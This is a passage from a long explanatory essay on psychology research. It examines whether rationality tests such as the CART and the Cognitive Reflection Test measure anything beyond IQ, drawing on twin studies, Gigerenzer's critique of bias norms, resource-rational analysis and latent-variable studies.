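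But the qualification "to some degree" is important, because Spearman thought that every test also measures something specific to itself, and the specific part can be what matters in practice. A piano tuner needs to hear pitch accurately, and a high IQ would be a poor substitute. The principle predicts that bias tasks will correlate with IQ, which Stanovich accepts, but not that they will measure only general intelligence.

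Stanovich had already given education as a reason to expect some correlation, and it could also explain part of this one, especially through the CART's subtests on numeracy and financial literacy. A defender of g would answer that more intelligent people learn more from the same lessons, which is why vocabulary is a good measure of g. A single correlation between two total scores can't settle this disagreement.

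Ritchie's conclusion is more moderate than his jokes about the book. He calls the link between the CART and IQ "strong, though not perfect", and accepts that poor rationality may explain some of the stupid things smart people do. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.695 means about a quarter of people with above-average intelligence are below average on the CART.

In *The Rationality Quotient*, Stanovich, West and Toplak anticipated the objection that the CART measures only intelligence. They noted that reading comprehension correlates with IQ at 0.6 to 0.7, about as strongly as the CART does, yet psychologists still find it useful to identify people who read much worse than their IQ would suggest, and to call their condition dyslexia. They added that they would be happy to learn that the objection was correct, because the public would more easily accept an intelligence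 test made up of practical judgements than one that asks about obscure words.

The comparison with dyslexia depends on whether the gap between a person's intelligence and rationality scores is real or mostly measurement error. When two tests correlate strongly, the difference between their scores is less reliable than either score, because subtracting removes what the tests have in common and leaves the errors of both. With a correlation of 0.695 and reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.9, the reliability of the difference is (0.88 − 0.695) / (1 − 0.695), or about 0.61, where 0.88 is the average of the two reliabilities. That is enough to show that some people are less rational than their intelligence would suggest, but not to diagnose one person with much confidence.

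### The jangle fallacy

In psychology, the jangle fallacy is the mistake of assuming that something is new because it has a new name. A thermometer relabelled as a "warmth gauge" would still measure temperature. Ritchie warns that a rationality test may be a similar case, since its name and unfamiliar questions don't prove that it measures anything new.

The usual safeguard is to check incremental validity, which is how much a new test improves on predictions made with an existing one. Suppose IQ accounts for 25% of the variance in how well people manage their money. If including a rationality test raises that figure to 26%, the test adds almost nothing. If the figure rises to 35%, the test adds a good deal, even if it correlates strongly with IQ.

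Ritchie was baffled that the CART's developers wrote in their preface that incremental validity did not concern them. That position is reasonable for people who only want to measure rationality, but Stanovich also claims that intelligence tests miss something. To support that claim, he has to show that people with equal IQs differ reliably on the subtests, and preferably that these differences affect their lives.

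### Bates's twin study

In a paper in the journal *Intelligence*, Bates used twins to find out whether rationality has causes of its own. Dolan (2025) describes the study in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*. Bates analysed data on 1,570 people from the Brisbane Adolescent Twin Study, including both identical and fraternal twins. Tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning and finding patterns in series of letters and numbers measured cognitive ability, and the CRT measured rationality.

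Bates compared three statistical models, which RiotIQ's *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*, a summary on the forum of an online intelligence test, sets out. In their simplest form, they lead to different expectations about twins:

| Model | What CRT scores depend on | What twins should show |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | A rational ability unrelated to g | One twin's vocabulary does not help to predict the other's CRT score |
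| Overlapping | g and a separate rational ability | It helps, but twins are more alike on the CRT than g can explain |
| Within g | g, as with any other mental test | It helps, and a separate rational ability explains nothing further |

Twin comparisons can separate these models, and the method is easiest to explain with a single trait. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, so identical twins should be more alike in any trait that genes affect. *The Genetic and Environmental Origins of Learning Abilities and Disabilities* gives average correlations for g of 0.86 between identical twins and 0.60 between fraternal twins. The difference, 0.26, reflects half of the genetic effect, so the whole effect is about 52% of the variance. Another 34% comes from what twins share by growing up together (0.86 − 0.52 = 0.34).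 The last 14% comes from experiences that only one twin had and from measurement error. The calculation assumes, among other things, that identical twins don't have more similar upbringings than fraternal twins in ways that affect their scores.

Researchers can make the same comparison across two different tests by correlating one twin's vocabulary score with the other twin's CRT score. A bad night's sleep or a careless mood can't produce this correlation, because the scores come from different people. If the correlation is clearly above zero, the two tests share some family influence, and if it is also higher for identical twins than for fraternal twins, that influence is at least partly genetic.

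Twin data can help distinguish a test that overlaps with g from one that measures only g. Suppose the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) has a loading of 0.70 on g, and identical twins correlate at 0.86 on g. If g were the only thing that made twins alike on the CRT, their scores would correlate at 0.70 × 0.86 × 0.70, or 0.42. A correlation of 0.60 would mean that the twins also shared something else that affected their scores, possibly a rational ability separate from g.

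Bates found that adding a separate factor for rationality did not improve the model. The CRT and the ability tests loaded heavily on the same factor, and both were strongly heritable. He concluded that the CRT is "a great little IQ test" and that cognitive ability explains nearly all of what he calls cognitive irrationality.

A single factor was enough to explain how the tests correlated within and between twins, which is better evidence for this view than the heritability of the CRT. Heritability is weak evidence because two traits, such as height and shyness, can both be heritable but unrelated.

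The strength of that evidence depends on the CRT's loading on g and its reliability. Commenters in another thread on the forum, *Study suggests that "rationality" can be used to measure one's cognitive ability*, read a loading of 0.70 from a diagram of the model. If they read it correctly, g accounts for 49% of the variance in CRT scores. Part of the rest is measurement error, which is large in a test with only a few puzzles. If the CRT's reliability was 0.6, g would account for about four-fifths of the variance that is not error (49 of 60 percentage points). If it was 0.8, g would account for about three-fifths. "Nearly all" fits a reliability of 0.6 much better than 0.8.

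A commenter in the thread also gives 0.93 as the genetic correlation between the CRT and g, meaning the extent to which the same genetic differences affect both. This is probably a misreading. The commenter also mentions an environmental effect of 0.37, and the squares of the two numbers, 0.86 and 0.14, add up to 1, as expected if they were the genetic and environmental effects on g itself. In that case, 0.93 means that genes account for about 86% of the differences in g in this sample, and it does not measure how much genetic influence g shares with the CRT.

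The same commenter noticed that the diagram includes genetic and environmental influences on the CRT that don't pass through g. If so, "within g" is a weaker result than it sounds. Vocabulary tests also have such influences, and psychologists regard them as good measures of g without equating vocabulary with intelligence. On this reading, Bates showed that the CRT belongs in an intelligence battery, but not that it measures only g.

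A loading of 0.70 is also compatible with the much lower figures that Stanovich's side tends to quote. Frederick found that the CRT correlated at 0.44 with SAT scores and at 0.43 with a short IQ test. If the CRT has a loading of 0.70 and another test has a loading of 0.60, the two will correlate at 0.42. Psychologists with much the same data can therefore appear to have found a strong link if they report the loading, or a moderate one if they report the correlation between two tests.

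Like Bates, other researchers regard the CRT as an intelligence test. Welsh, in *What is the CRT?*, describes a growing consensus that the test shares most of its variance with numerical and other cognitive abilities. *Italian adaptation and validation of the International Cognitive Ability Resource*, which tests a free set of ability items, cites researchers who consider the CRT ultimately a measure of intelligence.

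### A narrow sample of rationality

Even if the CRT measured only g, rationality could still involve more than g. The CRT's few puzzles don't test whether people can judge an argument against their own opinion, update a belief using a base rate, or choose consistently when the wording changes. Dolan mentions the small number of items as a limitation of Bates's study and suggests that larger sets of problems could confirm or refine the result.

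The jingle fallacy, the opposite of the jangle fallacy, is to assume that two things are the same because they have the same name. Bates risks committing it when he concludes from the CRT, which he calls a test of "cognitive rationality", that irrationality in general is not something IQ tests miss.

The CRT was still a fair test to choose, because Stanovich's own group had recommended it as a particularly good measure of miserly thinking. It records what people do rather than what they say about themselves. If the CRT is mostly a measure of g, the group loses one of its best examples.

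In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West acknowledge that IQ tests could overlap heavily with rationality without including any questions about it, and they treat this as an empirical question. A harder test for Bates would be a similar study that included the biases that correlate least with IQ, such as myside bias and framing, to see whether one factor is still enough. Burgoyne found a common ability behind only some rationality tests, which suggests that one factor might not be enough.

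The CRT also cannot represent the thinking dispositions that Stanovich assigns to the reflective mind. *Heritability of preferred thinking styles*, an earlier twin study, measured how much people prefer to think things through, rather than how well they do it. The first results were ambiguous, but a further analysis suggested that genes accounted for 34% of the differences in this preference, and experiences that twins do not share for the other 66%. The preference was also related to working memory capacity, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, and shared genetic effects accounted for 60% of that relationship. Dispositions are therefore not wholly separate from ability. But most of the variation in this preference was not genetic, whereas typical twin studies of adults find that most of the variation in g is.

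### How much rationality tests add

Toplak, West and Stanovich had looked for incremental validity in 2011, before Ritchie's review. They gave 346 students 15 classic bias problems, including the conjunction, framing and sunk-cost problems, and five logic problems in which a believable or unbelievable conclusion could mislead people. They combined the results into one score for rational thinking. The students also completed the CRT, tests of vocabulary and working memory, matrix puzzles, and questionnaires on thinking dispositions.

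The CRT correlated with the rational thinking score at 0.49, slightly more than the combined ability tests did, at 0.47. Together, the ability tests, the questionnaires and the CRT accounted for 35.6% of the variance in rational thinking. The three psychologists then worked out how much of this each kind of measure explained by itself:

| Source | Share of the variance in rational thinking |
|---|---|
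| CRT alone | 10.8% |
| Ability tests alone | 7.4% |
| Disposition questionnaires alone | 1.6% |
| Overlap of the CRT and ability tests only | 10.2% |
| Other overlaps | 5.6% |
| Unexplained | 64.4% |

The extra 10.8% of variance explained by the CRT is substantial for a test with three questions, and it raises the correlation between predicted and actual scores from about 0.50 to 0.60. Much of the remaining variance must be error, since the 15 bias problems formed a scale with a reliability of only about 0.48. The questionnaires added very little, which poses a difficulty for the theory that dispositions are what IQ tests miss. Toplak, West and Stanovich attribute this to the use of self-reports.

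A single general ability could explain these results without a separate rational trait. Suppose one factor has a loading of 0.62 on the ability tests, 0.65 on the CRT and 0.76 on the rational thinking score. Multiplying the loadings in pairs gives 0.40, 0.47 and 0.49, which are the three correlations in the study. The CRT would then improve the prediction because it is a second, partly independent measure of the same ability, just as a second thermometer improves an estimate of the temperature.

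A combination of vocabulary, matrix puzzles and working memory should be a good measure of g. But this explanation gives it a loading of 0.62, which would make it a worse measure than the CRT's three puzzles. That could happen if the students were very similar in ability. Otherwise, the common factor is some mixture of g, as IQ tests measure it, and a habit of checking tempting answers. Three correlations are too few to show which is the case.

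*Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct test, conducted as an adversarial collaboration, a study that researchers with opposing views design together. The researchers compared an eight-item CRT with eight mathematics problems of similar difficulty that had no tempting wrong answer. The CRT was better at predicting a wide range of beliefs, preferences and judgements, whereas the plain problems should have predicted them equally well if the CRT were useful only because arithmetic takes ability. The researchers attributed the whole advantage to reflection, and they also showed how to measure reflection with questions that involve no mathematics.

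The indifference of the indicator alone does not easily explain this result, because the two tests had the same subject, length and difficulty. But the study compared the CRT with a mathematics test, not a full IQ battery. Bates could reply that problems with lures are better measures of g than problems without them. He would then have to show that the CRT's advantage disappears after controlling for a broad set of ordinary ability tests. In the 2011 study, it did not disappear after controlling for three such tests.

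Ritchie had asked for evidence about important outcomes, and scores on other reasoning problems hardly count as important outcomes. Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff came closer to providing that evidence in 2007. They gave a varied group of adults seven decision-making tasks, on topics such as framing, sunk costs and overconfidence, and asked them about bad outcomes in their lives that better decisions might have prevented, such as missing a flight. People who did well on the tasks reported fewer of these outcomes. The relationship was still statistically significant after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability, demographic differences and how people said they usually made decisions.

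The added effect is statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, but it may be small, and the study relies on people to report their own mistakes honestly. Imperfect ability tests are a problem here too, since whatever part of g they miss can look like a separate competence. Even so, the study counts against the strongest version of the view that Ritchie and Bates defend, which implies that a decision-making test should predict nothing once ability is accounted for.

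## The view that bias tasks set the wrong standard of rationality

Stanovich and his critics Ritchie and Bates disagree about what IQ tests miss, but they accept the same answers to bias tasks as correct. Other psychologists, most prominently Gerd Gigerenzer of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, think those answers are often wrong. If they are right, a correlation between IQ and performance on bias tasks, whether high or low, reveals little about rationality.

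Someone can give a wrong answer without being irrational. Their attention may have lapsed, or the problem may need more mental capacity than they have. The psychologist may have applied the wrong norm. Or the person may have correctly answered a different question from the one the psychologist intended. Kahneman joked that these excuses resemble a defence lawyer's pleas of temporary insanity, a difficult childhood, judicial mistakes and entrapment, one of which is sure to work.

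Lapses of attention explain the least about why people make errors on these tasks. If the errors were random, a person who made one on one task would be no more likely to make one on another. But Stanovich and West gave the same people four kinds of reasoning test and found modest but clear correlations between nearly every pair, according to Hitchcock's (2000) review of Stanovich's book *Who Is Rational?*. Ulrich Hoffrage, a colleague of Gigerenzer's, objected that a tired or bored person might lapse on every test, which would also produce correlations. However, tiredness or boredom wouldn't explain why so many people choose the same wrong answer.

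### Gigerenzer on norms and wording

Gigerenzer's most radical objection concerns probability itself. On the frequentist view, a probability is how often something happens in a long series of similar cases. A single case, such as whether Linda is a bank teller, doesn't have one, so the conjunction rule would not apply to the Linda problem. This objection is weak, because the betting argument for coherence covers single cases too. Suppose two tickets offer the same prize, the first if Linda is a bank teller and the second if she is a feminist bank teller. Someone who would pay more for the second ticket is overpaying, because the first wins whenever the second does.

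His objection to the wording is more persuasive. In everyday English, "probable" can mean believable or plausible, and Linda is more believable as a feminist bank teller than as just a bank teller. People may also take "bank teller", next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this second misreading by changing the option to "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Errors fell from 85% to 57%, so the misreading explains some of them but not most. The change did not remove the ambiguity of "probable".

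Ralph Hertwig, another of Gigerenzer's colleagues, compared the Linda problem with an old experiment on children. Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget showed children 16 flowers, eight of them primulas, and asked whether there were more flowers or more primulas. Among eight-year-olds, 82% answered correctly. University students presumably understand as well as eight-year-olds that a part can't outnumber the whole, so Hertwig attributes their errors on the Linda problem to its wording.

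Asking about numbers of people removes much of the ambiguity. Far fewer people make the mistake when they are asked how many of 100 people who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage similarly rewrote base-rate problems to use counts such as "1 in every 1,000 people" instead of percentages, and the share of answers reached by Bayesian reasoning rose from 16% to 46%. Many people can therefore reason correctly about base rates when the numbers come in a helpful form. But more than half of the answers were still not reached by Bayesian reasoning, and patients still have to understand percentages when their doctors use them.

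Gigerenzer also argues that psychologists create some biases by their choice of questions. Suppose someone judges which of two cities is larger by which one has a team in the top football league, and this clue is right for 80% of randomly chosen pairs. Then 80% confidence is justified. A quiz writer who likes surprising answers will include more pairs where the clue fails, so the same person might get only 65% right and look overconfident. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting found that overconfidence largely disappeared when they drew pairs of cities at random.

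Stanovich and West accept that unrepresentative questions cause part of the effect, but they point out that real situations can be unrepresentative too. A talented school musician who enters a conservatoire is suddenly surrounded by other talented musicians. A student who stays as confident as before may spend too long in a career that will not work out.

### Simple rules that do well

Gigerenzer doubts that obeying logic and probability theory makes reasoning good. He prefers to judge a way of thinking by how well it works in the environment where people use it, a standard he calls ecological rationality.

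One of Gigerenzer's examples is a rule called take-the-best. To decide which of two cities is larger, a person considers the most reliable clue first. If it favours one city, they choose that city. If not, they go on to the next clue. The rule ignores most of the available information, yet it does surprisingly well. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested it on 20 prediction problems against multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues together. Regression was better at fitting the cases used to set the weights, 77% to 75%, but take-the-best was more accurate on new cases, 71% to 68%. Regression's weights partly reflected accidents in the first set of cases, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

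A decision rule can sometimes ignore information without losing accuracy. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi list conditions under which simple rules make accurate decisions, one of which is that each clue outweighs all the less important ones combined. The take-the-best rule decides by the most important clue that separates the options and ignores the rest. If four yes-or-no clues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, this rule always gives the same answer as a full weighted sum, because 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1, and 4 is more than 2 + 1.

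Overfitting is a danger when people predict new cases from limited data, but the bat-and-ball puzzle and the Linda problem give all the information needed to answer them, so that danger doesn't arise. The success of simple rules elsewhere may explain why people rely on them in the laboratory, but 10 cents is still the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle.

### Counting the cost of thinking

Thinking takes time and effort that a person could use for something else. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, set out a method for explaining human thought as the best use of limited computational resources. A researcher starts with the problem that a mental process has to solve, lists the strategies a mind could use, and works out which one best balances accuracy against the time and effort it takes. The researcher then compares the behavior that strategy predicts, including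 mistakes, with what people do, and revises the assumptions if they don't match.

Suppose someone is choosing between two electricity tariffs for the coming year, and the wrong choice would cost them £30. A full comparison takes an hour and always finds the cheaper tariff. Comparing only the price per unit takes five minutes and finds it 80% of the time. If the person values their time at £12 an hour, the full comparison costs £12. The shortcut costs £1 in time plus an expected loss of 0.2 × £30 = £6, or £7 in total. The shortcut is better by £5, but a psychologist who marked only the answers would score it lower and conclude that a person who made the full comparison was more rational.

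Which method is cheaper depends on how much a wrong choice costs, and the two break even at £55. For a mortgage where a mistake costs £3,000, the shortcut has an expected cost of £601, while the hour of comparison still costs £12.

Lieder and Griffiths explain anchoring along these lines. In their account, people start from a number they have just seen and adjust it step by step towards a better estimate. Suppose the starting number is 80 too high, each step halves the error, and a step is worth the effort only if it removes at least 8. The first three steps remove 40, 20 and 10. The next would remove only 5, so the person stops with an estimate that is still 10 too high. This leaves a bias towards the starting number, but removing it would take more effort than it was worth.

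Computer scientists have a similar standard. As Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi explain, an agent is boundedly optimal if no other agent with the same computational resources would achieve a higher expected utility. Finding the best action eventually is not enough, since a chess program that finds the perfect move after its clock has run out has still lost.

Philosophers have an even more basic reason for doubting ideal norms. Probability theory requires certainty about every logical truth, including those nobody has worked out, a requirement known as logical omniscience. Most people don't know the millionth digit of pi, so they could sensibly give a probability of 1 in 10 that it is a 7. But mathematics determines the digit, so the theory allows only a probability of 0 or 1.

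The philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued in his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality* that a finite mind cannot even keep its beliefs consistent. A hundred independent claims can be true or false in 2^100 combinations, about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that checked a billion combinations per second would need around 40 trillion years to check them all. Faster methods often work, but no known method is fast for every set of claims.

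Since no one can meet the ideal norms in full, no one has a duty to do so. The norms may still be useful for comparing people, as a perfect score is useful in an exam that nobody completes. Bias tasks also require very little of the reasoning that makes the ideal impossible to meet. The Linda problem takes one step of logic, which anyone who can read the question is well able to do.

It is less clear that people use their limited resources well. On his research page, *resource rationality*, Lieder treats resource-rational strategies as a "realistic normative standard" for judging and improving human reasoning. The neuroscientist Dobromir Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, argues that researchers can use resource-rational analysis as a method without assuming that humans are resource-rational. Replying to their commentators, Lieder and Griffiths (2020)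 described their approach as a methodological advance that can also help explain why thinking differs between people and how it could improve. The distinction between the method and a claim about people matters because a researcher who can choose how much time and effort to assume a strategy takes after seeing people's mistakes could make almost any mistake look optimal. The explanation is convincing only if the researcher measures that time and effort separately, or predicts how errors will change when the stakes go up.

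If this standard is correct, IQ may partly measure a person's capacity for thinking rather than how well they use that capacity. Someone with a small working memory could give more wrong answers than someone with a large one and be equally rational. This fits Stanovich's own model, in which IQ tests measure the algorithmic mind.

Stanovich and West found that capacity does not fully explain performance on these tasks. Some students with below-average scores for their university solved each of the problems, while 56% of those in the top quarter got the Linda problem wrong. Scores on different tasks still correlated after controlling for ability. Lieder and Griffiths could answer that the students had nothing at stake, so even an able one might reasonably not have made the effort.

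### Able reasoners as evidence for a norm

Gigerenzer has pointed out that early probability theorists changed their equations when the results clashed with the judgement of reasonable people, whereas psychologists now blame the people. Stanovich and West replied in 2000 that critics reject a norm only when most people break it. The critics also consider only the most common answer, although some untrained people give the normative answer on nearly every disputed task. Stanovich and West thought it mattered who those people were.

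Their argument relies on Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's idea that the better people understand a sound principle, the more readily they accept it. If so, more able or more reflective people should give the right answer more often, and a positive correlation between ability and the normative answer would count in favour of the norm. Some critics had already reasoned this way. In 1971 the psychologist Norman Wetherick, who defended the popular answer to the four-card task, said the task would be worth investigating if people who chose the supposedly correct cards turned out to be more intelligent.

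Stanovich and West compared students' answers with their SAT scores:

| Problem | Who gave the normative answer more often |
|---|---|
| Linda problem | More able students |
| Health programme, both wordings shown | More able students |
| Four-card task with an arbitrary rule | More able students |
| Disease test with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 | Less able students |
| Taxi problem | Less able students |
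| Whether a base rate matters for a diagnosis | No clear difference |
| Overconfidence | Almost no difference |
| Assuming that others share one's opinions | No difference |

In the Linda problem, the 121 students who made the mistake scored on average 82 SAT points lower than the 29 who avoided it, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The gap on the four-card task was similar, although only 17 of 214 students solved it. These results count against the critics, because if the popular answers came from intelligent inferences about what the questions meant, the more able students should have given them more often.

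However, ability may also affect how people read the question. Peter Ayton, a psychologist, suggested that people with more education or motivation to use mathematics might take "probable" in its mathematical sense, while others reasonably take it in another. This is consistent with Stanovich and West's own finding that the gap in ability shrank markedly or disappeared when they asked about numbers of people instead of probabilities. Their explanation, which also fits the finding, is that ability matters most when intuition and deliberate reasoning suggest different answers.

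Researchers can also test the idea about understanding and acceptance by explaining the norm to people. Slovic and Tversky did this with a problem by the economist Maurice Allais. In one version, people first choose between £1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million. Many take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of £5 million in the second. This combination violates expected utility theory, because both options in the first choice include an 89% chance of £1 million, and removing it from each gives the second choice. After reading arguments for both sides, people found Allais's case against the theory at least as convincing as the case for it, and they did not tend to move towards choices consistent with the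 theory.

David Hardman, another commentator, noted that Slovic and Tversky had set out to test, not endorse, the idea that understanding leads to acceptance, and that their results went against it. Deborah Frisch, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, added that if Stanovich and West were right, experts who reject the standard norms should be less intelligent than those who accept them, which is hard to believe of Allais, who rejected them.

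### Zero and reversed correlations

When the correlation was zero or reversed, Stanovich and West became less sure of the norm. In the taxi problem, 85% of a city's taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time says that the taxi in a night-time accident was blue. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was blue is 0.15 × 0.8 / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2), or 41%. More able students tended to give answers above 70%, closer to the witness's accuracy. Stanovich and West took this as a reason to listen to philosophers who question the norm for this problem. The norm is open to dispute because the share of blue taxis in the city may differ from their share in night-time accidents.

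The disease test leaves less room for dispute because it specifies a person picked at random, so the answer of about 2% follows from the numbers. Stanovich and West later found that the pattern partly reversed when they removed the phrase "false positive rate", which suggests that the phrase had confused people. They also counted every answer below 10% as Bayesian, so a student who repeated the base rate of 0.1% would have been marked correct. The more able students' answers were therefore a poor guide to the norm in this case.

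The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that rationality and intelligence are unrelated. Suppose the chance of finding a positive correlation with intelligence is 80% if a norm is right and 40% if it is wrong. Finding one then doubles the odds that the norm is right, while finding none cuts those odds to a third of what they were, because the chance of finding none is 20% if the norm is right and 60% if it is wrong. Stanovich and West accepted in 2000 that a missing correlation could be a warning sign, although a weaker one than a negative correlation. But in later work they treated many biases with no such correlation as failures of rationality that IQ tests miss. For example, Stanovich and his colleagues describe avoiding myside bias as a rational skill that intelligence tests do not assess, though critics dispute whether the bias is irrational.

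For most tasks there is no contradiction, because Stanovich and West claim only that the correlation is low, calling intelligence "no inoculation" against many sources of irrational thought. A correlation of 0.3 is enough for their argument about norms. Where a bias shows no correlation, they can point to the design of the experiment. Even if the norm is correct, ability should not help people who see only one version of a problem, so the lack of a correlation among them is not evidence against the norm. The positive correlation among people who saw both versions still supports it. They can argue similarly about myside bias, since SAT scores correlated at 0.37 with a task that required students to judge arguments without regard to their own opinions. This defence works only where some version of the task shows a positive correlation.

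### The charge of circularity

Adam Goodie and Cristina Williams, psychologists at the University of Georgia, objected that the argument is circular because it identifies able people by their right answers to reasoning questions and defines the right answers as the ones able people give. Stanovich and West had partly answered this by pointing out that nobody disputes the correct answer to a vocabulary question. They can avoid the circularity by using undisputed questions to find out who is able and then seeing how those people answer the disputed ones.

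Agreement among able people is only indirect evidence for a norm, since they can share a mistake or a habit of interpretation. Ayton compared relying on such agreement to holding an election in which people with higher IQs get more votes. Jonathan Baron, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts the standard norms but agreed that they cannot be established this way. In his view, norms come from analysing the structure of a decision, much as arithmetic comes from analysing what it means to count. Two drops of water added to two others may merge into one, but this does not refute the rule that two plus two is four.

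A more serious circularity would arise if psychologists used the same correlations with IQ both to choose the norms and to measure how closely IQ tracks rationality. Suppose five of ten tasks correlate with IQ at 0.35, three at zero and two at −0.10, for an average of 0.155. If psychologists dropped the five tasks without a positive correlation, on the ground that their norms must be wrong, the average would rise to 0.35, although nobody would have become more rational. To avoid this, psychologists need to justify each norm, and check that people understand the question, before they look at how the answers correlate with IQ.

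## How strong the correlation is, and whether rationality is one ability

Even researchers who agree on the right answers to bias tasks report very different correlations with intelligence, from about 0 to about 0.7:

| What researchers correlated with an ability test | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One classic bias, when each person sees only one version of the problem | About 0 |
| One probabilistic or scientific reasoning task | 0.20 to 0.35 |
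| Seven reasoning tasks added together | 0.55 |
| Seven decision-making tasks added together | 0.61 |
| All 20 CART subtests added together | 0.695 |

In the 2007 study by Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, participants' total scores correlated at 0.61 with their scores on Raven's matrices.

Most of these figures are compatible, because the correlation rises when researchers combine scores from more tasks, use more reliable tests or recruit people who differ more in ability. The same group of people could show a correlation of 0.30 on one task and nearly 0.70 on twenty tasks combined.

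### Adding tasks together

Suppose that k tasks each correlate with g at a, and with one another at b. Their total then correlates with g at

k × a / √(k + k(k − 1) × b).

Each added task increases the numerator, which is the part of the total that varies with g. The denominator, which is the spread of the total, grows more slowly because the tasks' individual quirks and errors partly cancel out.

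As an example, assume that each of 20 subtests correlates with g at 0.30 and with every other subtest at 0.15. These values are assumptions, not measurements from the CART. The top is 20 × 0.30 = 6, and the bottom is √(20 + 380 × 0.15) = √77, or 8.77. The total correlates with g at 0.68, although each subtest correlates with it at only 0.30. The same assumptions give these figures for other numbers of tasks:

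| Number of tasks | Correlation of the total with g |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.68 |
| No limit | 0.77 |

The 0.58 for seven tasks is close to the 0.55 that Stanovich and West found with seven real ones.

The total's correlation with g also depends on how closely the subtests correlate with one another. If the 20 subtests shared only g, they would correlate with one another at 0.09 (0.30 × 0.30), and the total would correlate with g at 0.81. If they correlated with one another at 0.30, they would have to share a good deal besides g, and the total's correlation with g would fall to 0.52. So a battery of tasks with little in common can measure g better than one whose tasks are closely related.

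The CART seems to lie between these cases. If its subtests count equally, a reliability of 0.86 implies that they correlate with one another at about 0.24 on average. For the total score to correlate with ability at 0.695, the subtests would have to correlate with ability at about 0.36 on average, slightly above the usual range for one task. Ability would then account for about 0.13 of the 0.24 (0.36 × 0.36), so the subtests must also share something else. This could be a rational ability, schooling, or parts of g that the short ability test missed.

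### A study with latent variables

Researchers can estimate latent variables to avoid the problem that a total depends on the number of tasks. In effect, they work out what the correlation would be with an unlimited number of tasks of the same kind. Alexander Burgoyne and his colleagues did this with 331 people aged 18 to 35, recruited from the Georgia Institute of Technology and the city of Atlanta. About half had been to college. Each person took ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality.

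One of the four was Wason's card task, in which people have to find the cards that could break a rule. In this version, they had to choose exactly two of the four cards.

Seven of these ten problems had arbitrary rules, and 4% to 8% of people solved each one. The other three had practical rules, such as that beer drinkers must be at least 21, and 6% to 15% of people solved each one. The wording matters a great deal. Stanovich and West had raised the success rate on the drinking problem by 50% by asking people to imagine being a police officer in a bar.

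The conjunction test had seven problems like the one about Linda. One of the two base-rate tests used stereotypes. In one problem, a study has 5 engineers and 995 lawyers as participants. One of them, Jack, is an introverted man who reads science fiction and writes computer programs, and test-takers had to say whether he is more likely to be an engineer or a lawyer. The normative answer is "lawyer", which 24% chose. The other base-rate test had eight problems that required a numerical probability, including the taxi problem and a version of the disease test in which the police breathalyse a random driver.

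People did badly on all four tests:

| Test | Average result | Expected from guessing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card task | 0.7 right out of 10 | 1.7 | 0.66 |
| Conjunctions | 2.3 right out of 7 | 3.5 | 0.69 |
| Base rates with stereotypes | 2.2 right out of 6 | 3 | 0.46 |
| Base rates with numbers | Wrong by 41 percentage points | – | 0.44 |

Someone guessing at random would have scored higher than the average person on the card task, the conjunction problems and the stereotype problems, because these have tempting wrong answers. If less able people guess more often, some of them will outscore people who read the question carefully but chose the tempting answer, and the correlation between ability and performance will be too low.

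Guessing can also create a correlation where there should be none. Researchers often measure attitudes to risk with a list of choices between a gamble and a sure sum. Suppose someone with no aversion to risk would take the gamble in eight of ten choices. A person with the same attitude who chooses at random will take it in about five, and so will look averse to risk. The meta-analysis *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* concludes that the apparent link between ability and risk attitudes comes from errors that researchers mistook for preferences. On that evidence, ability helps people choose what they want but does not change how much risk they want to take.

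### The correlation of 0.54

Burgoyne and his colleagues found that the latent variable for rationality correlated at 0.54 with the one for general intelligence, so the two shared 29% of their variance. They also tried a model that fixed the correlation at 1, as it should be if the two abilities are the same, and it fitted the data significantly worse.

They then found that the rationality tests had something in common apart from g. Conjunctions loaded 0.73 on a separate rationality factor and 0.45 on the general factor, stereotypes 0.48 and 0.31, and the card task 0.27 and 0.20. This separate factor would not have appeared if each test measured only g and something specific to that test.

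It is less clear whether that factor should be called rationality. It mainly reflected scores on the conjunction test, and the card task contributed little. Some of the conjunction problems and all the stereotype problems describe a person who fits a stereotype and then offer two options, so the two tests may correlate partly because of their format. Burgoyne and his colleagues accept this possibility and describe the factor as mainly a measure of reasoning about probability.

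Some of the answers scored as correct are also open to question. In one stereotype problem, Kurt works on Wall Street, wears Armani suits, and comes from a group in which 3 people live in a condo and 997 in a farmhouse. If his description is 300 times as common among condo residents as among farmhouse residents, the odds that he lives in a condo are 300 × 3/997, or about 0.9 to 1. A person who thinks it is 1,000 times as common should answer "condo", which is scored as wrong.

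The latent variable excluded the base-rate problems with numbers because more able people made larger errors on them. Error size correlated at 0.32 with scores on Raven's matrices. People who did well on the other rationality tests also made larger errors on these problems, which counts against the idea that all four tests draw on one ability.

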